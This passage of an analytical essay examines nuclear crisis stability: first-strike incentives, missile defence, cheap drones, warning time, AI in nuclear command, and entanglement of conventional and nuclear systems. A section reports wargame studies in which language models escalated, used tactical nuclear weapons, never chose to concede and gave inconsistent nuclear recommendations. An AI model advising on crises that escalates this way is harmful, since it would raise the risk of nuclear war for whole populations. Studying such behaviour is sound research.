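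Putting more warheads on each missile also gives a state more reason to strike first. *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled two sides with 1,000 vulnerable missiles each. With one warhead per missile, the ratio of the cost of striking first to the cost of striking second (C1/C2) was about 1. With three, it fell to about 0.6, because one hit could then destroy three enemy warheads.

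Kent also recommended that both sides disperse their forces early in a crisis, although many people think that putting nuclear forces on alert makes war more likely. He argues that dispersal raises the enemy's C1 and lowers one's own C2. This is right once the launchers are hidden, but he neglects the hours before that. Suppose Southland's dispersal will eventually raise Northland's C1 from 30 to 80, but immediately frightens Northland into raising p from 20 percent to 40. Northland has a reason to wait both before the dispersal begins and after it is complete. While the trucks are still leaving their garrisons, though, p is already 40 percent and C1 is still close to 30, so Northland has a reason to strike then.

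### Do a few surviving warheads deter?

How low C1 could fall in practice depends on how leaders would view a small retaliatory strike. The political scientist Robert Jervis and other theorists of the "nuclear revolution" argued that nuclear weapons had made war between major powers so destructive that these states would stop competing intensely for military advantage. People who share this view usually think a few surviving warheads, or even the possibility of a few, are enough to deter an attack.

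Old estimates of the damage from a nuclear attack offer some support for this. *Stability* (1958), a secret American paper, estimated that fewer than 100 Soviet missiles could destroy the United States beyond hope of recovery. If the first 100 warheads do most of the harm, reducing the enemy's retaliation from 2,000 warheads to 200 barely changes C1.

Lieber and Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that survivability comes in degrees and that states compete over it, each trying to protect its own weapons and threaten its rival's. Press adds in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023) that deterrence has to work in "dark times", against an enemy who is enraged or desperate. Almost every nuclear-armed government seems to agree about its own arsenal. China was the exception for many years, but it has since begun building a force that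 would be sure to retaliate.

Long and Green's research on American efforts to track Soviet launchers and submarines supports the same conclusion, since the United States is unlikely to have spent so much on finding weapons it thought it could never usefully attack. Green later described in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) how the United States sought nuclear superiority late in the Cold War instead of accepting that both sides could destroy each other.

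In *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, a critical review of Lieber and Press's book, Craig and Amadae (2021) object that this evidence is mostly about military planners. When war threatened over Berlin and Cuba, American political leaders made major concessions to avoid it, even though their arsenal was far larger than the Soviet one. Craig and Amadae also argue that a state can follow a policy for decades without the policy being rational. The United States refused to recognize communist China for 30 years before reversing that policy.

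Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. Leaders who can still have peace compare C1 with an expected loss close to zero, so the prospect of losing even one city deters them very strongly. But suppose Northland's leaders think war is 80 percent likely. Waiting then carries an expected loss of 80, so a few surviving warheads will deter them only if they consider losing a few cities more than 80 percent as bad as absorbing a full attack. Some leaders might, but many would think it much better to lose three cities than 100.

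The theory of the nuclear revolution therefore seems weakest when war already looks likely. Its best defence is that frightened leaders back down before they reach that point, as they did in the Cuban missile crisis. That crisis is good evidence of how leaders behave when they can still back down, but much weaker evidence of what they would do once they had concluded that the enemy would attack regardless.

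Lieber and Press's view is more plausible in this case, since small improvements in counterforce can matter once p is high. Press also thinks that accurate weapons may reduce leaders' inhibitions. The distance at which an explosion destroys a hard target grows with the cube root of the explosion's power, so halving the average miss allows a warhead one-eighth as powerful to be equally effective. Smaller warheads that explode in the air could destroy silos with little fallout, and some conventional weapons may eventually do so with none. But killing fewer people in the enemy's country does not stop its surviving warheads, and leaders might back down again, as they did in 1962 despite a large advantage.

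### Does uncertainty hold attackers back?

Not knowing what C1 will be may also deter attackers, which is the idea behind Wu's "first strike uncertainty". AI could add to this uncertainty by helping the defender hide its weapons. Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Press cites as part of a debate on the subject, considers whether AI can deceive sensors as effectively as it can improve them. If it can, an attacker might see 50 launchers on its screens without knowing which were real.

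Uncertainty about who would strike first can also restrain states. In *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, Canavan (2001) modelled two fairly aggressive states that must decide whether to enter a confrontation. In one case, the penalty is 0.33 for striking first, 0.74 for being struck first, and 0.38 for staying out, because each state would like to do some damage to the other. A state certain of going first would enter the confrontation. If each had an even chance of going first, the expected penalty for entering would be about 0.54 and both would stay out. Either state would enter only if it were at least about 88 percent sure of going first.

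This protection largely disappears when war seems likely. Leaders can no longer choose to stay out, so the same fear of going second becomes a reason to hurry. Uncertainty about the result of a strike also restrains them less. Suppose Northland's strike has an even chance of leaving it with a loss of 5 or a loss of 55. The average is 30, so the threshold is the same as for a certain loss of 30, unless its leaders give extra weight to the worse outcome. In peacetime they almost certainly would, because they could avoid the gamble by doing nothing. But if they expect an attack, waiting is also a gamble, with a worse possible outcome.

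The state hiding its weapons is uncertain too. Press notes that even people who doubt AI's ability to find weapons accept that it will make states less confident that their own forces would survive. Northland may doubt that it can find Southland's launchers while Southland fears that Northland already has. If Southland then prepares to fire early, Northland's p rises even though neither force's survivability has changed. Uncertainty therefore gives states a good reason not to start a crisis, but it can't be relied on to prevent a first strike once a crisis is under way.

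### What missile defence does to an imperfect strike

A first strike doesn't have to destroy every missile if the attacker can shoot down the ones that survive. Suppose Southland has 1,000 warheads, of which 250 would survive a Northland first strike. Southland would then fire all 250 at Northland's cities.

| Warheads Northland can intercept | Arrive if Southland strikes first | Arrive if Northland strikes first |
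|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 100 | 900 | 150 |
| 250 | 750 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

A defence that can stop 250 warheads would let 750 through in a full attack, but it would stop all retaliation if Northland struck first. Kent called this "conditional survival" because the country survives only if it strikes first. In the last row, which he called "assured survival", Northland is safe either way and has no need to strike. A country that builds defences gradually has to pass through the dangerous stage of conditional survival to reach assured survival.

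Southland's position also gets worse, because its missiles may achieve nothing if it waits and it knows that Northland's C1 has fallen. It therefore has more reason to fire early, even if Northland's leaders honestly regard the interceptors as protection.

Golden Dome, which President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, is the US programme to defend the whole country against missile attack. It is meant to counter Russian and Chinese missiles, whereas earlier national defences were designed for small attacks from countries such as North Korea. Assured survival against Russia would require it to stop about 2,600 long-range warheads. Conditional survival against China might require it to stop only about 30, if CSIS is right about how many Chinese warheads could survive an American attack in the 2030s. A defence far too small to make Americans safe could therefore still frighten China.

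Better sensors make such a defence more plausible. Press says new American naval radars are 35 times as sensitive as the ones they replace, so a few ships could help protect an area the size of the United States. He thinks the radars weaken the retaliation a damaged force could deliver, though he doesn't expect them to create an impenetrable shield.

Decoys are the obvious way to counter a missile defence. In 1991 Kent estimated how much a Soviet defence would reduce the effect of 1,000 American warheads aimed at 1,000 targets. With 200 interceptors that each had a 70 percent chance of success, the Soviet Union would save 14 percent of what it valued. If the Americans replaced 20 warheads with 400 light decoys, the figure fell to 11 percent. But if the defender could ignore decoys and see which warheads were heading for the most valuable targets, the Soviet Union would save 32 percent. All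 three cases assumed the same number of interceptors, so the result depended heavily on what the radars could distinguish.

The best argument for missile defence is that it can also weaken a first strike. Interceptors that protect silos and command posts leave more weapons for retaliation, which raises the enemy's C1. Interceptors can also stop an accidental launch or a small attack by a third country. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, accepted that some level of defence might do these things without weakening stability between the superpowers. But they concluded that nationwide defences generally weaken it, and that the first phase of the system the United States was then planning seemed to exceed that level. Their reasoning applies even more to China today, whose arsenal is much smaller than the Soviet Union's was.

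### Surprise attack in conventional war

The fear of striking second is older than nuclear weapons. In 1941 the United States sent its best bombers to Clark Air Base in the Philippines, hoping to deter Japan. According to NuclearPolicy101's *Deterrence* (2025), crews parked them wingtip to wingtip for quick takeoff, which made them such a good target that they encouraged Japan to strike first.

Conventional surprise attacks are more tempting than nuclear ones because the attacker may expect to come out ahead. Schelling covered this case by letting h, the value of a successful surprise attack, exceed 1, the value of peace. A state that is sure of surprise wants to attack even if it has no fear of being attacked. If it has only a chance Q of achieving surprise, and gets nothing otherwise, it prefers peace as long as Q × h is less than 1. If h is 1.5, it prefers peace only while Q is below two-thirds.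 Anything that makes surprise easier could therefore raise Q above the threshold and lead a state that had preferred peace to attack.

Cheap drones may make an arsenal vulnerable to a first strike. Combat aircraft, warships and large satellites are few, expensive and slow to replace. A plane on an airfield is also easy to find, so a drone with terminal guidance can attack it without choosing its own target. At $10,000 each, 150 drones would cost $1.5 million, while a single modern fighter costs tens of millions. The attack could therefore be worth the cost even if only ten drones got through, as in Ukraine's strikes on well-defended Russian sites. Ships move, so a weapon fired from far away may have to search for its target and select it without a person checking. Selecting the right target is easier at sea than on a crowded road, but the weapon could still hit a merchant ship.

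Small drones can also be hidden near their targets before a war, as Israeli agents did in Iran in 2025. A government watching for tanks and aircraft to gather at the border would get no warning. A peaceful neighbour would also struggle to reassure anyone, because it can't prove its lorries contain no drones. Both Q and p could therefore rise. This seems to me the strongest reason to expect cheap autonomous weapons to make surprise attacks more common.

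Cheap drones may favor the defender, first because they are poor targets for a surprise attack. Suppose Southland keeps 10,000 drones, ten in each of 1,000 sheds. If Northland strikes first and destroys 100 sheds, Southland still has 9,000 drones, and Northland has gained very little. Schelling made the same point about bombers: 200 that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving.

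Southland could then use its drones against the invasion. Northland's transports have to cross the strait in the open, and its troops will need supplies every day. Drones have more often helped the defender in Ukraine because attacking forces are exposed in the same way. If Northland expects its ships to be sunk in the second week, it has less reason to bomb airfields on the first day, even if the bombing would go well.

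Recent surprise attacks have destroyed expensive equipment more reliably than they have ended wars. Ukraine's 2025 drone attack left Russia with most of its long-range bombers, and Iran kept firing missiles after Israel's opening strikes in June 2025. Azerbaijan won in 2020, but only after weeks of ground fighting. A leader who wrongly expects a quick victory may still attack.

The incentive to strike first depends heavily on what forces each side has. Two states that rely on fighters at a few large airfields would each have a strong reason to strike first in a crisis, and cheap drones would strengthen it. They would have much less to gain if they relied instead on scattered drones and missile launchers. Most armed forces have a mix of concentrated and scattered forces, and those that fight far from home can't easily do without big ships and crowded bases.

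Satellites may be the easiest to move from the first group to the second, because the United States is already adding hundreds of small satellites to its few large ones.

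## Does faster sensing and strike leave leaders less time to decide?

Leaders facing a nuclear attack would have very little time to decide, but so far AI has done little to shorten it. The time depends mainly on how far the missiles have to fly, and an attack from a nearby submarine already allowed only minutes during the Cold War. AI could save a minute or two of briefing, and better sensors might give hours of extra warning. But both could also do harm indirectly, by making a government doubt that its weapons would survive an attack. That government would have more reason to fire them on warning, or to let a machine make part of the decision.

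### Where the minutes go

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the US nuclear command system would respond to an attack. Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' exhaust. Radars then look for the missiles, because the system requires warning from two independent kinds of sensor. Officers hold a series of conference calls to assess the warning and bring in the president, who proves his identity with codes from a card and picks a response. The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a short encrypted message, which missile crews check before they fire.

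Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for missiles from another continent, and only minutes for missiles from a submarine. The table divides this time among the steps, using assumed figures. In this example, Northland is attacking Southland's silos, and Southland wants to launch its missiles before the warheads land.

| Step | Long-range missiles, landing at minute 30 | Submarine missiles, landing at minute 10 |
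|---|---|---|
| Detection: a satellite sees the exhaust | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Confirmation: a radar sees the missiles | 1–10 | 1–3 |
| Briefing: officers reach the president and explain | 10–13 | 3–6 |
| Choice: the president decides | 13–24 | No time |
| Transmission: the order goes out | 24–26 | 6–8 |
| Execution: crews check the order and fire | 26–30 | 8–12 |

Southland's president has 11 minutes to choose in the first case. In the second, even an instant choice comes too late, because the last missiles wouldn't launch until minute 12. If the silos were farther inland and the submarine could hit only the capital by minute 10, the order would only have to go out by then, which would give the president two minutes to choose.

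Confirmation takes longer for the long-range attack because ground radar can't detect objects below the horizon. A missile from another continent rises above the horizon only after several minutes, and a hypersonic glider, which flies lower, appears later still. Radar confirmation could also come late for an attack from the south, even if satellites detected it quickly. Hays notes that the United States has shut its southward-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and that in 2021 China tested a weapon that could approach from the south.

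### Which steps can AI shorten?

The briefing is the easiest step to shorten, because software can combine reports and draft options in seconds. If AI cut it from three minutes to one, Southland's president would have 13 minutes to choose in the long-range attack. In the submarine attack, the crews would have just enough time to launch their missiles, but only if the president chose instantly.

AI can't help a ground-based radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon. More satellites could help by tracking missiles after their engines burn out, and the United States is building networks to do this. But Hays points out that the new satellites' data will vary in quality, and that many of the satellites won't have passed the strict certification required of older ones. Officers will have to decide how much to trust the data. Using one program to process both the infrared and the radar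 data is also risky, because a single error could make two supposedly independent sensors agree.

Little time can be saved in the remaining steps. Satellites already detect missile exhaust almost at once, and radio signals travel at the speed of light. Much of the delay in carrying out an order is deliberate. Two people must independently confirm the order, and most American warheads have electronic locks that open only with a code. Hays explains that the designers of these locks wanted to slow the process down and leave room for human oversight. Removing such checks might save a minute, which seems too little to justify losing them.

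AI doesn't give the president more time to choose, but it may influence the choice. People under stress tend to trust a machine's conclusion over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial from an advocacy group, warns that commanders may receive a set of machine-written options that leaves out more creative ones. Presidents already choose from a menu of prepared plans, though, and software that could quickly adapt those plans to the crisis might give them more options.

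Earlier warning could add far more time than any of these savings. If Southland's satellites see Northland's launchers leaving their garrisons three hours before an attack, Southland can hide its own launchers and move its leaders somewhere safer. But an exercise looks much like preparation for war, so the earliest warnings are also the least certain.

Horowitz and colleagues argue that well-designed automation could give leaders more time in a crisis, and Hays agrees that clearer warning data would allow longer discussions with more advisers. But governments might not use the time that way. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also promised to keep a human in the loop, but that person could still have less time to decide.

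### Why would anyone fire on warning?

A government under nuclear attack can launch on warning, fire after the first explosions, or ride out the whole attack and retaliate with the weapons that survive. According to Hays, American plans contain elements of all three, and the United States deliberately keeps its likely choice unclear. Russia's published nuclear policy lists reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against Russia among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon says that China is moving towards launch on warning, though CSIS doubts that China's warning system is good enough yet.

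Britain and France have less need to launch quickly, because their missile submarines at sea can wait. Each British prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell the submarine captains what to do if an attack has cut off all communication. The prime minister can therefore take days to make that decision in advance.

Leaders have more reason to launch on warning, before an attack lands, when fewer of their missiles would survive it. Suppose Southland has 100 missiles. If 80 would survive an attack by Northland, launching on warning saves only 20 and risks starting a nuclear war by mistake. If five would survive, launching on warning saves 95, and Southland's leaders may accept the risk. They would then have minutes to decide instead of hours, even though Northland's missiles arrive no faster than before.

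The main way better sensors could shorten decision time is probably by tracking mobile launchers. A launcher that Northland can follow all day is no safer than a silo, so Southland may decide to fire its missile as early as it would fire one from a silo. It may do so even if it overestimates Northland's sensors.

Launching on warning has serious drawbacks even for a frightened government. A state can recall its bombers after takeoff, but Hays notes that the United States can't stop its long-range missiles after launch. Launching on warning also fails against drones hidden near their targets, like the ones Israeli agents used in Iran in 2025, because missile-warning satellites detect the exhaust of large rockets.

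### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts how the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a computer error and decided not to report an attack to his superiors. The system showed only five missiles, and Petrov expected a real attack to involve many more. The alarm apparently came from sunlight on high clouds, which the satellites registered as rocket exhaust.

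Petrov may not have been the last safeguard. If he had reported an attack, his superiors could have waited a few minutes for radar confirmation, which would never have come. In 1979 a training tape caused a false warning at the American command that watches for missile attacks. Officers convened a threat conference but, according to Hays, never moved on to the next stage, a missile attack conference.

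Petrov doubted the warning because it didn't fit his idea of how a nuclear war would begin, an idea that didn't come from the sensors. A program might learn the same idea from simulated attacks, but there have been no real ones to check it against.

Software can also make existing fears worse. The Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that its operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm their suspicions. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

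How much leaders should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose Southland's warning system never misses an attack and raises one false alarm every ten years.

| Chance of an attack this week | Chance that an alarm is real | Same, if AI makes false alarms ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 (peacetime) | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 (tension) | 34% | 84% |
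| 1 in 20 (severe crisis) | 96% | Over 99% |

In peacetime, even the improved system's alarms are usually false. The middle row is the most dangerous because frightened leaders may think they are in the bottom row. They would then treat an alarm as almost certainly real when the odds were about two to one that it was false. A more reliable system protects them much better against that mistake, which is a good argument for using AI in early warning if it reduces false alarms. It would be hard to prove that it does, because false alarms are rare and the record contains no real attacks.

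### How much AI do nuclear command systems use?

Automation in nuclear command is decades old. Horowitz and colleagues note that states have used software with fixed rules in early warning, command and missile targeting. The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not contact the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

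Dead Hand could in principle have given Soviet leaders more time, because they didn't have to fire on warning to be sure of retaliation. But a junior officer might have had to decide whether to start a nuclear war based on a few sensor readings and a dead telephone line. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states most worried about their second-strike capability to be most willing to accept such risks.

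Modern AI appears to have a much smaller role, at least in the United States. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp (2026) concluded in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Some nuclear uses were advancing, such as protecting command networks from hackers.

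The Arms Control Association gives a more alarming account, saying that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into both conventional and nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp's account seems more reliable for the United States because it separates conventional from nuclear systems, and it fits Kristensen and Korda's judgement that the nuclear uses are mostly support work. There is much less public evidence about Russia and China.

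AI can still affect a nuclear decision from outside the nuclear command system. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. In a nuclear crisis, the president's advisers would rely on the same kind of intelligence analysis.

### Could machines escalate before people step in?

In conventional war, weapons may one day react to each other faster than people can. Suppose Northland and Southland both have automated coastal batteries that fire without a person ordering each shot. A Northland battery mistakes a flock of birds for a drone and fires one missile. Southland's battery fires back, and the two sides keep exchanging fire every ten seconds, with each salvo one and a half times as large as the last. After two minutes, a single salvo contains about 130 missiles (1.5^12), and the officers on both sides may still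 be trying to find out who fired first.

If each battery instead returned 0.8 times as much fire as it received, the exchange would soon die out. The outcome therefore depends more on the rules for returning fire than on speed, and either government could program its batteries to stop and wait for a person to decide. But neither government can inspect the other's software, and each may fear that pausing will give the enemy an advantage.

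Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, draw on Cold War experience to argue that autonomous weapons will spread easily, cause an arms race and make crises more likely to escalate. A common comparison is the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of value within minutes. The market recovered, and a stock exchange can suspend trading, but two countries at war have no higher authority that can suspend the fighting.

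No recorded military incident closely matches this scenario. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that accidents had often raised tensions between countries, but no accidental war was known to have occurred. The nearest examples involve an automated system on only one side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British and an American warplane, killing three airmen. The aircraft and the batteries were on the same side, so nobody fired back. In Ukraine, both sides use huge numbers of drones, but people still make most decisions to attack, and one more exchange of fire would hardly be noticed amid the existing fighting.

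The lack of observed cases is only mildly reassuring, because armies have rarely used two such systems against each other. The scenario should still count as a plausible danger.

### Are machines easier to lose?

Drones may also make escalation less likely, because losing one kills nobody. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by putting national security professionals through simulated crises in which an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players who lost a drone responded with more restraint. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate.

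This evidence is about how people decide to react to a lost machine. It is little reassurance about weapons that return fire automatically, unless someone has programmed them to treat a lost drone as less serious than a lost crew. Leaders may also send drones on risky missions that they would never give to a pilot, so incidents could become more common even if each one is milder.

### Would a machine make a nuclear threat more believable?

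A government might give up decision time on purpose. Threats to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz compare automation to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. Fear of retaliation wouldn't stop a computer from launching, so a threat to let it decide may seem more credible.

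They tested the idea in three British experiments. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Respondents first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon. The explicit threat left the final decision either to President Putin or to an AI system linked to Russia's early-warning sensors. Each person in the first two experiments saw one of these two threats, while the MPs in the third saw both.

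| Compared with a threat that Putin would carry out himself | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
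| Did it make an accident seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

The first experiment stressed that a computer would make the final decision. The later ones dropped that sentence, which made them a harder test. Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, 35 percent of respondents given a vague warning thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56 percent of those given an explicit threat.

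The MPs were less willing to defy the machine but no more convinced that it would fire. The researchers suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought that a machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) later summarized the automated threats as more credible and more effective, which is too strong for the MPs.

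The scenario also told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government might not know whether such a threat was a bluff, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that this doubt could weaken the threat. If the system really were switched on, a false alarm like the one in 1983 could set off a nuclear attack, with no officer like Petrov in a position to stop it.

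### What do language models do in simulated crises?

Researchers have also had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of countries in a crisis. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models. In each run, eight copies of one model played eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing among 27 kinds of action, from trade deals to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios.

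Every model escalated at least somewhat, often suddenly. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7 percent of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without safety training. These models are now very old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

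Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was told it was a mistake. This happened at least once in 86 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 ended up in an all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had replaced its less extreme choice.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. But Payne's deadline was the turn on which the game ended, and it didn't reduce the time the models had to think. The result is therefore evidence about what a model does when it is about to lose, but not much evidence about hurried decisions. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the change.

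Models recommended nuclear use far less often in a later study. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked them to recommend one of five responses. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of individual choices. Payne's two-player games lasted about 16 turns on average, or roughly 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would include at least one (1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 0.47). The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, because Payne's models competed against an opponent, while Jensen's only answered a question.

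None of these studies can show how a government would behave, because a model does not risk losing a city, have allies to consult or answer to generals who might object. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial and says that researchers need to compare such simulations with human behaviour before relying on them. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their format left out choices such as asking for more information. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than the models in their study.

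The studies are more useful as tests of a model that might advise a government. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. An adviser with enough time could discover this inconsistency by repeating the question, but a president with 11 minutes would probably see only one answer.

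## How could a conventional war of drones and missiles turn nuclear?

A conventional war could turn nuclear by accident if one side attacks radars, satellites or bases that the other side also needs for its nuclear forces. The victim may not be able to tell whether the attacker is trying to win the conventional war or preparing a first strike. Ukraine has hit Russian warning radars and bombers, India has hit Pakistani bases with suspected nuclear missions, and nobody used a nuclear weapon in response. But such cases are very few, and Ukraine could not have disarmed Russia.

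### Shared radars, satellites and bases

In *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?*, Acton (2019) uses "entanglement" for the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces. He traces the word to the political scientist John Steinbruner, who pointed out in 2000 that Russia's early-warning radars would be close to any fighting in Central Europe, so even a minor war there might damage them.

Acton's example is the American satellites that detect missile launches. They pick up conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, and can alert missile defences. If Russia fired conventional missiles at targets in Europe and American interceptors kept stopping them, Russia would have a good military reason to attack the satellites. If it did, the United States would be less able to see a nuclear attack coming, and might conclude that one was on its way.

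Acton calls such strikes "incidental attacks" because the damage to the nuclear command system is a side effect. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives several reasons why they are becoming more likely. Conventional weapons can now reach more satellites and distant radars. The United States has cut back on spare systems since the Cold War to save money, and it increasingly uses the same communications for nuclear and conventional operations. American, Russian and Chinese plans for conventional war all include attacks on the opponent's command systems.

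New weapons can also entangle equipment that used to be separate. Ground radars can barely detect long-range gliders, so if the United States deployed conventional ones, Russia would need its early-warning satellites to spot them. American commanders would then have a new reason to attack those satellites.

Separating nuclear from conventional forces would be expensive, because a country would need extra satellites if each could serve only one kind of force. Acton also suspects that few people in defence ministries have recognized the danger. The debate was almost entirely American for years, until Dvorkin, Topychkanov and colleagues set out Russian and Chinese views.

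### From a damaged radar to a nuclear war

Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, distinguishes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use. The most familiar is crisis instability. If Southland loses the radars it needs to launch on warning, it may fear that its missiles are next and fire them while it can.

Southland might also escalate when its missiles are safe, if it mistakes the loss of its radars for a sign that Northland is about to use nuclear weapons. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning".

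The third mechanism, the "damage-limitation window", applies to a state that plans to destroy enemy missiles if a war turns nuclear. The plan depends on satellites and communications, so if the state is about to lose them, its leaders may feel they have to act now or give up the option. Acton has since stressed that an American attempt to do this would almost certainly fail against Russia or China. The window could still be dangerous, because political leaders may not know how likely the plan is to fail.

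Hacking makes all of this harder to judge, because an intruder who is only reading the traffic on a warning network can look much like one who is preparing to shut it down.

### Why command systems are a weak point

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems may be easier to destroy than the missiles and submarines they control, though much of the debate about first strikes concerns the weapons. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, estimates that even the United States has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of targets connected with its missiles, bombers and submarines. An attacker would only need to delay a launch order long enough to hit the missiles, not destroy the whole system.

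Suppose Southland has 100 hidden launchers and four transmitters that can send them a launch order. It also uses the transmitters to direct its air force. Each transmitter has a 50 percent chance of surviving a nuclear first strike, so the chance that at least one survives is about 94 percent (1 − 0.5^4). If Northland destroys three of the transmitters with conventional missiles to ground Southland's aircraft, the chance that a launch order would get through after a nuclear first strike falls to 50 percent.

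If Southland's retaliation would do damage of 80, Northland's expected loss from striking first has just fallen from 75 to 40. If being struck first would do damage of 100, striking first now makes sense for Northland once it is 40 percent sure of a Southland attack, instead of 75 percent. Southland's officers can make the same calculation, even though Northland hasn't hit any launchers and may not have intended this effect.

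Press points out that the United States has begun almost every major military operation since 1991 with strikes on radars, communications and leaders. Against a nuclear-armed country, such strikes could damage the nuclear command system because it shares equipment with conventional forces, or because American intelligence has misjudged what a site is for. The strikes may also kill the leaders who control the nuclear weapons. After the opening strikes of 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, some Iranian units apparently fought on under general instructions, and it would be frightening if a nuclear force operated the same way.

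Some states also need more from their command systems than others. A government that only wants to retaliate against a nuclear attack needs to send one simple order. Pakistan, North Korea and Russia also rely on nuclear weapons to stop a stronger conventional army. To halt an invasion with a few nuclear weapons, a government has to know where the enemy is and which of its own launchers are left, send them new orders, judge the effect and then negotiate, while bombs are falling on its headquarters. Press therefore thinks even modest damage could push such a state into dangerous steps, such as letting local commanders decide when to fire. He would be surprised if a major war in Korea stayed conventional. He considers the risk lower in a war over the Baltic states, but still very worrying.

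Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject most of this reasoning. They argue that a state under attack always has options besides using its nuclear weapons or losing them, and that almost any of these is better than starting a nuclear war. They also note that countries have often attacked systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing one.

Kroenig and Massa's first point is a good answer to anyone who thinks a damaged radar leads straight to a launch. It is a weaker answer to Press, because the alternatives to a launch include dispersing launchers and raising alert levels, which an opponent may mistake for preparations to strike. Kroenig and Massa also suggest that entanglement can deter attacks, since leaders may decide that hitting a shared system is too risky. That could well be true, but it is hard to reconcile with their advice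 that the United States can plan such attacks "without undue fear" of escalation, because entanglement only deters people who think the risk is real.

### Ukraine's strikes on warning radars

On 22 May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked a radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia, that detects ballistic missiles. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that satellite images later showed damage to at least one of the station's two radars. Ukraine also attacked a similar radar at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

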